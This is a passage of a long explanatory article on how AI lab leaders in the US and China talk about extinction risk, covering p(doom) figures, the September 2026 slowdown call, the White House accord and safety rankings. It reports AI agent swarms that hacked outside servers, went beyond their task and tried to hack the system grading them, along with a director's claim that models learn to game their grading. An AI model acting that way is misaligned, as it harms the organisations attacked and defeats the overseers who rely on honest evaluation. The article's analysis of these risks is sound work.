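An estimate also depends on how people respond to the danger, and speakers seldom say what response they are assuming. For this reason, *If Anyone Builds It* objects to giving a single p(doom). One person may have a high estimate because she thinks the world cannot prevent the disaster, and another because he thinks it can but won't. If listeners mistake the second view for the first, they may give up on preventing the disaster, and the forecast would then help cause it. The site favors giving several probabilities, one for each way society might respond. None of the lab leaders in the table has done this.

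### What a percentage can mean

One way to estimate the probability of disaster is to list the steps that would lead to it, estimate the probability of each and multiply them. This forces people to show where the risk comes from, but it can also produce figures that are too precise. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, appeared just over a year after its author published an estimate of 3.38%. There may have been good reasons for the change, but an estimate that grows fivefold in about a year was too uncertain to give to two decimal places.

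None of the lab leaders' figures, as quoted, came with a calculation. They are closer to personal judgements, which can be given a definite meaning by treating them as betting rates. Someone who bet on extinction could not collect after winning, so the money has to come first. Leaving interest aside, someone who puts extinction within ten years at 10% should think it fair to receive $90 today and pay back $100 in ten years if people are still around.

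Minton Beddoes similarly asked Musk whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20% chance of blowing up and killing him. He answered, "Yes, but you can't do anything about it." We can infer little about his odds from that answer, but it fits his earlier remark that even if AI turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

Other people use a percentage mainly to convey that they do not know. Axios suggested that inside a lab a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while outsiders hear it as they would an aircraft's failure rate. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, gave this kind of answer in 2023 when he accepted an interviewer's range of more than 10% and less than 90%, which rules out little besides confidence in either direction. When Legg gave his own estimate, he added that he didn't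 think anybody had a good one.

The usual objection to all such numbers is that they make a guess look like a measurement. AI has never wiped out a species, so forecasters have no past frequency to start from. They also can't build a track record on this question, because nobody would survive to score a correct prediction of extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who has himself put the danger at 10 to 20%, told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "really just making a wild guess".

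The reply is that verbal estimates are usually worse. "Not zero" rules out almost nothing, and Pichai's "pretty high" could mean 3% to one listener and 60% to another. "10 to 25%", though imprecise, excludes both, and someone who disagrees can say by how much. People also have to decide what to do before the evidence is in. *If Anyone Builds It* doubts that the figures are anywhere near reality, but argues that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify stopping AI research.

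If a chief executive says 10 to 25% and means it as a probability, listeners can fairly conclude that he does not regard the danger as negligible. That distinguishes him from LeCun, whose figure is at least a thousand times smaller. But the estimates don't support finer comparisons, such as whether Amodei is more worried than Musk or whether either has changed his mind since 2023.

The reply is also hard to apply to people who use 10% as a polite way of saying "I have no idea, but it could be serious." Their 10% cannot go directly into a calculation of expected deaths, because they did not mean it as a quantity. Musk and Hinton have both given 10 to 20%, and so did Amodei at first. The agreement may reflect a shared judgement, but 10 to 20% is also a convenient answer for anyone who wants to sound worried without sounding hopeless, and people may have picked it up from one another.

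### How researchers answered

Surveys avoid some of these problems because everyone answers the same question. In a 2022 survey of 738 people who had attended NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main academic AI conferences, 48% saw at least a 10% chance that the outcome of AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Extinction is only an example in that wording, so some respondents may have had other outcomes in mind, and the question as quoted has no deadline.

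In a 2023 survey, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked AI researchers a better question: how likely was AI to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, within the next 100 years? The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. The mean is higher because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. This seems to be the latest large survey of researchers with a comparable question.

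Amodei's 25% is five times that median. The 20% that Musk gave Cruz is four times the median, for a period at most a tenth as long. By the same constant-risk formula, 5% over a century is about 0.05% a year, so Hubinger's minimum is about twenty times as high. This comparison exaggerates the disagreement if the typical researcher expected the danger to be concentrated in a few years mid-century. The researchers also answered before most of the progress that alarmed Hubinger, and some would presumably give a different number now.

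Leaders may also speak differently in private. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute, said in May 2023 that he had not met anyone in the AI labs who put the risk of "blowing up the planet" below 1%. In August 2024 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the companies thought there was "maybe a 5 or 10% chance" of losing control and facing extinction. Both men want stricter limits on AI, and neither named the people he was describing. Even so, Russell's range was lower than the one Amodei had given publicly the year before.

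## Warnings, denials and the 2026 call to slow down

Most statements by American lab leaders about the danger of AI include no probability estimate. Sam Altman has publicly described the danger since 2015, with examples ranging from the end of humanity to a badly designed social media feed. Several of his rivals think the danger is overblown. In September 2026, Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, and other chief executives had to say whether they agreed.

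### Altman's changing line

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill every human, which he thought a superhuman machine could do. Altman then ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and did not yet lead an AI lab.

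By January 2023 Sam Altman was chief executive of OpenAI, which had just released ChatGPT. He told StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter, that the good case was so good that anyone describing it sounded crazy, and that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". He had described much the same outcome in 2015, but now he presented it as the worst of a range of outcomes and did not say how likely it was. In the short term he worried more about accidental misuse.

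That May, Senator Richard Blumenthal read the 2015 sentence to Altman at a hearing and supposed that he had been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. He told the senators that the technology could "go quite wrong" only after another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. The extinction statement came out two weeks later with Altman's signature.

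Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* is much calmer. He wrote that the takeoff had started and had so far been less weird than one might expect. He still put alignment first among the problems left to solve, but his example of a misaligned system was a social media feed that keeps people scrolling against their long-term wishes. When a podcast host asked for his p(doom) that October, he said only that it was big enough to take seriously.

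Altman probably talks less about death partly because his company has grown richer, but his venues also changed, from a personal blog to essays that customers and senators read closely. His position shifted again in 2026. According to Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, Altman wrote on X that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He doesn't mention extinction in those remarks, but he asks for more than the 2023 statement did.

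### Leaders who play the danger down

Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis have warned more consistently. Musk told an audience at MIT in October 2014 that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and likened building it to "summoning the demon". Hassabis told the Guardian in October 2023 that the world must take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change.

Yann LeCun, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and Jensen Huang have all played down the danger, but only LeCun has come close to denying it outright. In October 2024, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the Wall Street Journal that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." His two main arguments were that superintelligence was nowhere near, because language models could not plan, reason or understand the physical world as well as a house cat, and that a machine could be intelligent without wanting to dominate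 anyone.

The first argument is much less convincing now, because by the summer of 2026 groups of AI agents were breaking into other companies' computers. The second still holds but is limited, because an AI system can do great harm in pursuit of an ordinary task without wanting power for its own sake.

In a live broadcast in 2017, Zuckerberg called people who drum up doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". In July 2025, when he announced that Meta would build "personal superintelligence" for everyone, he conceded that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

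Pichai told the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. Four months later he called the underlying risk "pretty high". He may well believe both, but governments had come to Paris to attract investment as much as to discuss safety, and someone who heard only that speech would have underestimated his concern.

Huang, whose company makes the chips that most AI companies use, has been the most openly impatient. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, quoted him as saying that AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

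### September 2026

The September warnings followed a summer of break-ins by AI systems. According to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July that a combination of its models, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model still in testing, had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had hacked into three other organisations during tests, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. Some observers noted that people had switched off some of the safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

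*Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 1,134 employees of AI labs had already signed a letter in July asking the American government to build the means to pace AI development. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed. His warning should be counted with Altman's among those from lab leaders, though it drew far less attention than what followed.

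Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives" in a post on X. Axios reported that the post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

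Neither man is a lab leader, and Hubinger's "we" could mean Anthropic, his team or safety researchers in general. But Hubinger went further than Amodei, his chief executive, ever had, and it was hard for Amodei to avoid commenting. President Trump had already dismissed fears of extinction as he left Dallas on Thursday 10 September.

That Saturday, Amodei published his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for his change of mind about speed. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI. He thought this had drastically sped up progress since about the start of the summer. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them.

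The damage was small that time, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, this is closer to bounded loss of control than to extinction, although he expected the damage to keep growing if AI became more powerful without better safeguards. His scenario was less terrible than Hubinger's and had a much more specific timeframe.

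He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
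3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

The second step may break antitrust law because it requires competitors to agree to hold back their products. Stanciuc reported that Amodei asked Washington for a waiver. Amodei also insisted that companies would keep training models but take longer to make them safe, so pacing did not mean halting.

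Amodei wanted a slowdown in 2026 but had not signed the pause letter in 2023. He said the extra time would have been of little use then, because the models of 2023 could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. Using them to study those dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he thought that even one or two more years of such work could greatly reduce the risk. The argument is plausible, but it depends on companies spending the time on alignment rather than on catching up with one another.

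Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span. Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis thought the details needed work but the direction was correct.

Trump disagreed. On 13 September, at his resort in Ireland, he told reporters that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He acknowledged that guardrails were possible, but said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. The next day, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026), he said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT".

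Zuckerberg and Huang also objected. Zuckerberg argued that every lab already had the responsibility, incentive and ability to train its models safely, and that legal liability would punish those that failed. Huang said that market forces were enough and the industry needed no new laws. Both arguments depend on each company being trusted to deal with its own share of the danger, even if that danger is large. Amodei argued that a company under competitive pressure often can't be trusted to do so.

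### What each man agreed to

The table sets out where seven chief executives and chairs stood by 16 September, mostly as Huamani recorded it.

| Leader | On a coordinated slowdown | What he offered or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Proposed it | Access for outside evaluators, whatever other companies did |
| Altman (OpenAI) | Agreed | The same access at OpenAI |
| Musk (xAI) | Agreed | No new commitment; earlier, he had suggested that rivals test each other's models for a week or two |
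| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Agreed with the direction | A standards body to test models, probably with industry funding |
| Nadella (Microsoft) | Welcomed "deliberate pacing", but not under the control of a few companies | Support for the idea of embedded evaluators |
| Zuckerberg (Meta) | Opposed | Each company looks after its own safety |
| Huang (Nvidia) | Opposed | Each company sets its own pace, without new laws |

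Only Amodei and Altman committed their companies to anything specific. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Musk's endorsement also had a commercial side, since Anthropic is a major customer for his data-centre capacity.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed that developers should build advanced AI safely, but accused Anthropic of making the problem worse by treating Claude as if it were a person. Both sides accept that advanced AI is hard to control, but they may still find it difficult to agree on a common standard.

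Two weeks after dismissing the warnings, Trump brought together OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) explained in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

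Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Amodei signed but told reporters the pact was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks thanked the president for getting companies to accept responsibility. Zuckerberg and Huang also signed, within two weeks of opposing Amodei's plan, which suggests that the pact required little of them. Altman was giving a keynote in California that day, and TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) named OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the executives at the White House.

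Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the first of his steps was under way by late November, with evaluators at work inside Anthropic. He also praised the White House for moves towards an incident hotline with China. He was still sketching the law that would make other companies join in. It had five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

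He again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also objected to treating AI as having a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and good choices could make it very small. This is in slight tension with the 25% estimate he gave Axios in 2025, unless that figure was his guess about how people would actually behave.

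Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, found this optimism frustrating. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he complained that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. The complaint is fair for the opening of Amodei's essay, which lists the choices that matter in training a superintelligence but gives little evidence that making the right ones would be enough to keep it under control.

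### A director's warning and a lawsuit

Paul Christiano, whose separate probabilities for takeover and mass death appeared earlier, gave the starkest warning of the autumn from anyone with authority over a lab. He had once led alignment research at OpenAI, and he returned on 9 September 2026 to join its board and safety committee. Axios quoted him as writing that if people built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected humanity to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die".

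In November he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. According to Forbes Australia, he argued that training rewards models for scoring highly, which is not the same as helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face is a small example of this.

As a director, Christiano is not a lab leader in the sense used here, but his warning is harder to set aside than one from a staff researcher or an academic, because directors can question a chief executive and vote to replace one. He warned of an AI takeover, which need not kill everyone, and did not give a number for "high". His 2023 estimate for a takeover had no such deadline. He seems more worried now, at least about the next few years, but the two statements don't show how much more.

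On 12 November, the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business. According to Claims Journal, the nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models. They relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity.

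Whatever its chances, the suit gives company lawyers a new reason to dislike executives speaking openly about the danger, because the plaintiffs can quote a chief executive who says his product might kill everyone. But keeping quiet offers limited protection, since the nonprofits also sued Meta, even though Zuckerberg has long played down the danger.

### Are the warnings marketing?

For at least as long as people have talked about p(doom), they have suspected that AI companies benefit from fear of AI. Critics charge that a company calls its product dangerous either to convince customers and investors that it is powerful or to bring about rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

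The timing in September lent support to the first explanation, that the warnings were marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, and Axios noted that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications gaffe or calculated "fear marketing". Amodei's January 2026 essay had met the same suspicion, and Quartz wrote that it read partly as a "positioning statement". A company that seems both frightened of its technology and uniquely careful with it may appeal to cautious customers and to researchers looking for a job. Amodei says that Anthropic's reputation for responsibility helps it recruit.

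There is also evidence for the second version. After the September essay, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, called for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China and for a national testing law that would let the government stop unsafe models. Both measures would burden some rivals more than they would Anthropic. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in his own company. Huang had made a similar accusation in June 2025, which Amodei called an outrageous lie.

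However, several of the warnings predate the products they are said to advertise. Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon in 2014, Altman wrote his blog post before OpenAI existed, and Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016. Altman's case is weaker evidence, because the danger soon became part of OpenAI's pitch to donors and researchers. It would also be unlikely advertising for a company's head of alignment science to announce that the company has no plan for controlling superintelligence. In his January essay, Amodei listed AI companies themselves among the risks and admitted that this was awkward for a chief executive to say, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

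If warnings of danger helped sell AI, the largest technology companies would presumably issue them too. Instead, Meta and Nvidia have argued against such warnings, and the heads of Google and Microsoft have mostly been cautious. This is a good argument against the claim that the warnings are marketing, but it is incomplete, because Anthropic and OpenAI were young companies that had to persuade people they were about to build something momentous, while Google and Microsoft already had customers. The sceptics also have interests of their own. Huang plainly does, since a slower race could mean fewer orders for Nvidia's chips.

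Lab leaders' public warnings, including Altman's, are better evidence of concern where they have hurt the leaders or their companies. In 2023 a chief executive risked little by signing one sentence that committed him to nothing. By autumn 2026 the warnings had helped provoke a lawsuit, public outrage and a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. Many of the president's supporters had come to hate Amodei. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", although Basu also reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. On the same day the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

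Anthropic even warned prospective investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, which leaked in September. This is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems, because lawyers list every conceivable risk in such documents so that shareholders cannot complain later. But a prospectus is also an unusual place to advertise. Commercial interest probably explains a good deal about which rules Anthropic asks for and when it speaks, but it explains much less well why its leaders, and more than a thousand employees across the industry, would say such things at all.

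## What the heads of Chinese AI companies have said

Outside Z.ai, no head of a leading Chinese AI company seems to have said publicly that AI could kill everyone. Most of them talk about AI as an opportunity, and the dangers they mention are usually commercial. Eric Xu of Huawei gave the fullest answer of any of them to the American warnings of September 2026. He said Chinese developers might not be far enough along to notice the risks and should speed up.

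### Eric Xu's answer

Xu is one of the senior executives who take turns as Huawei's chairman, so he counts as a lab leader. On 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei published his essay, he took questions from reporters at the company's Connect conference in Shanghai. Most of them asked about chips, but one wanted to know what Huawei thought of the American calls to slow down. In the Chinese transcript that Jiemian News published, Xu argued roughly as follows:

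1. Chinese models are nearly all open source, so anyone can see how far they have got.
2. The leading American companies have more computing power, and perhaps only they know how far they have got.
3. People in China may not feel the same risks strongly. China still has to pick up its pace, and when it can really feel those risks, it may see things as the Americans do.
4. Developers have to control AI's risks as well as develop it, so that it does good (向善) and not evil (向恶).

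Xu's remarks are starker in English. In Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026), he says that Americans can perceive a type of risk that model providers in China "cannot", whereas Jiemian's Chinese text says only 感受并不强烈, "do not feel strongly". Reuters also quotes him as saying that Chinese companies may need to speed up "to the level that they could also feel the risks", which makes feeling the risks the goal. In Jiemian's version, the country has to speed up anyway and may feel the risks later. The New York Post went further than Reuters and made seeing the dangers the purpose of speeding up, as Stan noted in *‘Speed up their pace’* (2026).

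Huawei apparently does not object to the starker version. The technology site IThome reported that the company published the questions and answers itself on 5 October, and the sentences IThome quoted are close to the English. The text that Xinzhixun, which covers the chip industry, ran on 2 October is also close, but it was probably translated back from English, because it has the English word "infrastructure" in the middle of a Chinese sentence. Huawei had more than two weeks to cut the answer before publishing it, which makes it stronger evidence of what the company thinks than an off-the-cuff answer to a reporter normally is.

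Xu didn't mention extinction, loss of control or any other specific outcome, but unlike LeCun, he didn't deny the danger. He allowed that the Americans may be seeing something he cannot check, and that Chinese labs might agree with them if they saw it too. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, made a similar point to the Wall Street Journal, according to Stan. She thought people at American labs might see more dangerous things because progress there was faster and closer to the frontier.

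Xu's reasoning also resembles Amodei's. Amodei defended his refusal to back a pause in 2023 by arguing that the models of the time were too weak to misbehave in ways worth studying. Xu in effect makes the same argument about Chinese models in 2026. They disagree about what to do mainly because Amodei thinks his own models are no longer too weak.

Advancing until the danger becomes noticeable works only if the early signs come well before the worst harm and leave time to stop. Amodei allowed six to twelve months between the attack on Hugging Face and a swarm of agents that could take over the internet, which isn't long for a company that has only just started to worry. Chinese developers can also learn from the American accidents without repeating them, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed theirs. A company that releases its models openly, as Xu says most Chinese companies do, cannot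 take one back if it discovers the danger afterwards.

Huawei also has a commercial reason to favor fast AI development, because it is China's main domestic supplier of AI training equipment, in a chip market that Reuters put at $50 billion. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip arm HiSilicon, told the same press session that he expected six or seven Chinese labs, presumably potential Huawei customers, to be training models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) within two years.

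However, Xu didn't need more customers when he spoke. He said Huawei could not make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, and he expected the shortage to last until about 2029 worldwide and perhaps longer in China. Commercial interest may explain why he would never call for a slowdown, but not why he conceded that the Americans might be right. If anything, Huawei's supply problems will slow Chinese labs more than his advice will speed them up.

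Others at Huawei sound more enthusiastic. Two days before Xu spoke, the 21st Century Business Herald reported a talk to new employees by Guo Ping, who chairs the supervisory board. He called AI the company's greatest opportunity, though he admitted that Huawei had failed to dominate in large models despite starting early. The newspaper also recalled that Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder and chief executive, had told the People's Daily in June 2025 that AI was "perhaps the last technological revolution" in human society. Ren expected the revolution to take decades or centuries and thought that China had many advantages in it, so he does not seem to have meant that AI would cause extinction.

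### DeepSeek: a leaked meeting and a near miss

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, rarely speaks in public, and Beijing has told the company not to talk to the media without approval. *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* (Yao, 2026) describes two interviews, from May 2023 and July 2024, as the most complete public record of his views. In them, he said that DeepSeek's goal was AGI and that he was motivated more by curiosity than by any business plan.

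In July 2026, a 42-page transcript of a closed meeting with investors began to circulate. According to the file, Liang met the investors on 20 May for three hours and 44 minutes. Speech-recognition software produced the text, an AI system tidied it, and nobody marked who was speaking. Yao could find neither the recording nor any confirmation from DeepSeek. But Li and Wen (2026) reported in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that an institution which had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the contents. The transcript is probably reliable enough to show what Liang thinks, but not to quote him word for word.

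The closest Liang has come to discussing extinction risk is a remark about a "gradual singularity" (渐进的奇点). It is one of 52 remarks from the meeting that the Chinese outlet Elsewhere collected separately, with a warning that they might differ slightly from the original. Liang described AI progress as a staircase. Last year's step was models that reason in writing before they answer, this year's is agents, and the next is continual learning, which lets a model keep learning on the job as an employee does. After that, he thought, models might be able to do everything people can, including developing better AI models, and robots would be the last step.

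Liang treats this recursive self-improvement, which alarmed Amodei enough to call for a slowdown, as a stage in DeepSeek's plan. He said that DeepSeek builds its next model primarily for its own use, because a model that helps its developers is the fastest way to AGI.

In the transcript, Liang called 克制 (*kezhi*), "restraint", a core strategy. He meant commercial restraint: charging modest prices, giving models away and not chasing users. He thought this would raise DeepSeek's chances of achieving AGI, so it is close to the opposite of what Amodei wanted. The word could easily mislead an English reader, because a headline about DeepSeek's restraint in September 2026 would have looked like support for Amodei.

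Liang may have said something about catastrophe during those four hours. The business news site Huxiu published the text with a warning that it had not heard the recording, and opened with a long summary of DeepSeek's vision, technical plans, pricing, competitors and management. The only risk mentioned in the summary is that staff might leave. An editor choosing highlights for a business audience could have left out a passing remark about safety, so the summary is at most weak evidence that Liang didn't mention catastrophe.

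Chen Deli, a researcher at DeepSeek, has given a much darker speech than anything attributed to Liang. In November 2025, he told the World Internet Conference, a large state-backed event in Wuzhen, that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He said AI would eventually free people from work completely, which might sound good but would "shake society to its core".

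Chen was talking about jobs and social upheaval in this speech, though people who want a Chinese counterpart to Altman or Amodei often cite it. He spoke at a prominent event, in front of officials, and said "will" where most executives say "may", but he doesn't run DeepSeek, so he belongs with Evan Hubinger and other staff researchers. Mass unemployment may make a society miserable and violent without causing extinction, and nothing in Chen's remark implies that people will have lost control of the machines. Amodei has given similar warnings about unemployment, and nobody counts those as statements about extinction.

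### Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and the younger companies

Jack Ma gave the clearest denial by the head of a Chinese company, and one of the earliest, in a debate with Elon Musk at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 29 August 2019. Ma was then Alibaba's executive chairman and stepped down twelve days later. He said he didn't think AI was a threat, and that computers might be clever but people were much smarter, having invented them. Musk replied that this sounded like "famous last words".

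The debate took place in 2019, before companies were selling large language models, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese executives think now. Alibaba's leaders have since abandoned Ma's reason for being calm. Eddie Wu, the current chief executive, expects machines to become smarter than people and wants Alibaba to build them.

The table lists some of the better-known remarks about AI by Wu and the heads of the other companies, including any dangers they named.

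| Leader | When and where | Remark |
|---|---|---|
| Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba | September 2025, Alibaba's Apsara conference, Hangzhou | AGI is certain to arrive, and the final goal is a superintelligence (超级人工智能) that improves itself and surpasses humans |
| Joe Tsai, chair of Alibaba | March 2025, investment conference, Hong Kong | He could see the start of a bubble in the building of data centres |
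| Robin Li, chief executive of Baidu | October 2024, Harvard Business Review conference | An AI bubble would burst, and about 1% of companies would come through it |
| Pony Ma, chief executive of Tencent | September 2018, World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Shanghai | AI should be knowable, controllable (可控), usable and reliable |
| Pony Ma | May 2023, Tencent shareholders' meeting | AI is an opportunity that comes once in several hundred years, like electricity |
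| Yang Zhilin, chief executive of Moonshot | January 2026, AGI-Next meeting, Beijing | Developers should control the risks of AI, but fear should not stop them |
| Yan Junjie, chief executive of MiniMax | July 2025, World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Shanghai | AGI will come, and it will serve everyone |
| Liang Rubo, chief executive of ByteDance | January 2024, all-staff meeting | ByteDance had been slow, and only began discussing GPT in 2023 |

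Yang came closest to discussing extinction. He told the audience that he had asked Kimi, his company's own model, whether it would keep developing AI that might one day threaten humanity. Kimi's answer was yes, because giving up would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and Yang agreed. He raised the possibility in front of his peers as a hypothetical, mainly to explain why he would continue anyway. He didn't say how likely he thought it was.

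Robin Li warned about the survival of companies, not humanity, and Liang Rubo worried about his company being late to AI. Pony Ma's principle that AI should be "controllable" is closer to the language of AI safety, and a runaway system would plainly violate it. But he proposed it in 2018 as one of four general principles, and by 2023 he was comparing AI to electricity.

More recent remarks from Chinese companies are consistent with Wu's. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Chinese lab leaders were talking openly about recursive self-improvement in November 2026. Z.ai wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". American leaders also talk about it with excitement, but the Chinese remarks lack the Americans' warning that it might kill everyone.

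### What the Future of Life Institute found

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, has published the most systematic comparison of how companies and their leaders talk about extreme risk. Its AI Safety Index grades companies on their safety practices, and one indicator covers communication about extreme risks. The table combines the institute's written findings from late 2025, some of them carried over from that summer, with newer grades for information sharing as a whole from the *AI Safety Index* (2026).

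| Company | The company on extreme risks | Its leaders on extreme risks | Information sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regularly raises them | Regularly raise them | B+ |
| OpenAI | Sometimes raises them | Sometimes raise them, in a milder tone than before | B− |
| Google DeepMind | Rarely mentions them | DeepMind's leaders regularly do, Google's do not | B− |
| Meta | Rarely addresses them | Rarely address them | D+ |
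| xAI | Does not share information about them | Musk has often warned of them | D |
| Z.ai | Does not discuss them | Increasingly engage with them | D |
| Alibaba | Rarely engages with them | Rarely engage with them | D |
| DeepSeek | Researchers and policy staff increasingly engage | Do not discuss them | D− |

The institute describes Meta and Alibaba in almost the same words, so its findings don't divide neatly by country. It considers DeepSeek the only company whose leaders do not discuss extreme risks at all. Even that entry is a little generous to DeepSeek, because the main evidence that its staff are engaging with "existential risks" is Chen Deli's speech about jobs.

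The grades need more caution than the written findings because they partly measure a company's relationship with the Future of Life Institute. One of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether a company endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which the institute ran. Another is whether the company took part in the institute's survey. Z.ai returned its answers, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

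The institute wants leaders to speak about extinction and treats silence as a fault. Someone who thought such warnings were baseless would reverse the table's ranking and consider DeepSeek the most sensible company on it. Among the seven reviewers, David Krueger had the idea for the 2023 extinction statement, and Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi signed it. Their involvement doesn't make the findings wrong, and readers can check the findings through links to the original remarks, which most newspaper comparisons don't provide.

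The July 2026 edition is harsher about what the Chinese companies do. None of the three had published a safety framework, and the reviewers thought their ratings owed more to Chinese regulation than to the companies' own efforts. The web version of the *AI Safety Index* advises all three that leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity".

But the index also suggests that leaders' statements are not a reliable measure of their companies' safety. xAI failed overall, as DeepSeek did, although Musk has given numerical estimates of the danger more often than any other chief executive. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. They also judged that leaders' public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match how the companies behaved.

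The evidence for that edition stops at 3 June 2026, before the break-ins and the call to slow down. The index also leaves out Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance, Moonshot, MiniMax and Huawei, which make up most of the Chinese side, so it cannot show that their heads were silent.

### What the companies sign as companies

Chinese AI companies have been more willing than their leaders to sign safety documents. On 24 December 2024, seventeen companies endorsed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The alliance is an industry body that works closely with a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The first list of signatories includes every Chinese company in this comparison except Moonshot, eight of the nine. ByteDance signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine, MiniMax is listed as Shanghai Xiyu, and DeepSeek appears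 as "DeepQuest" in the English text.

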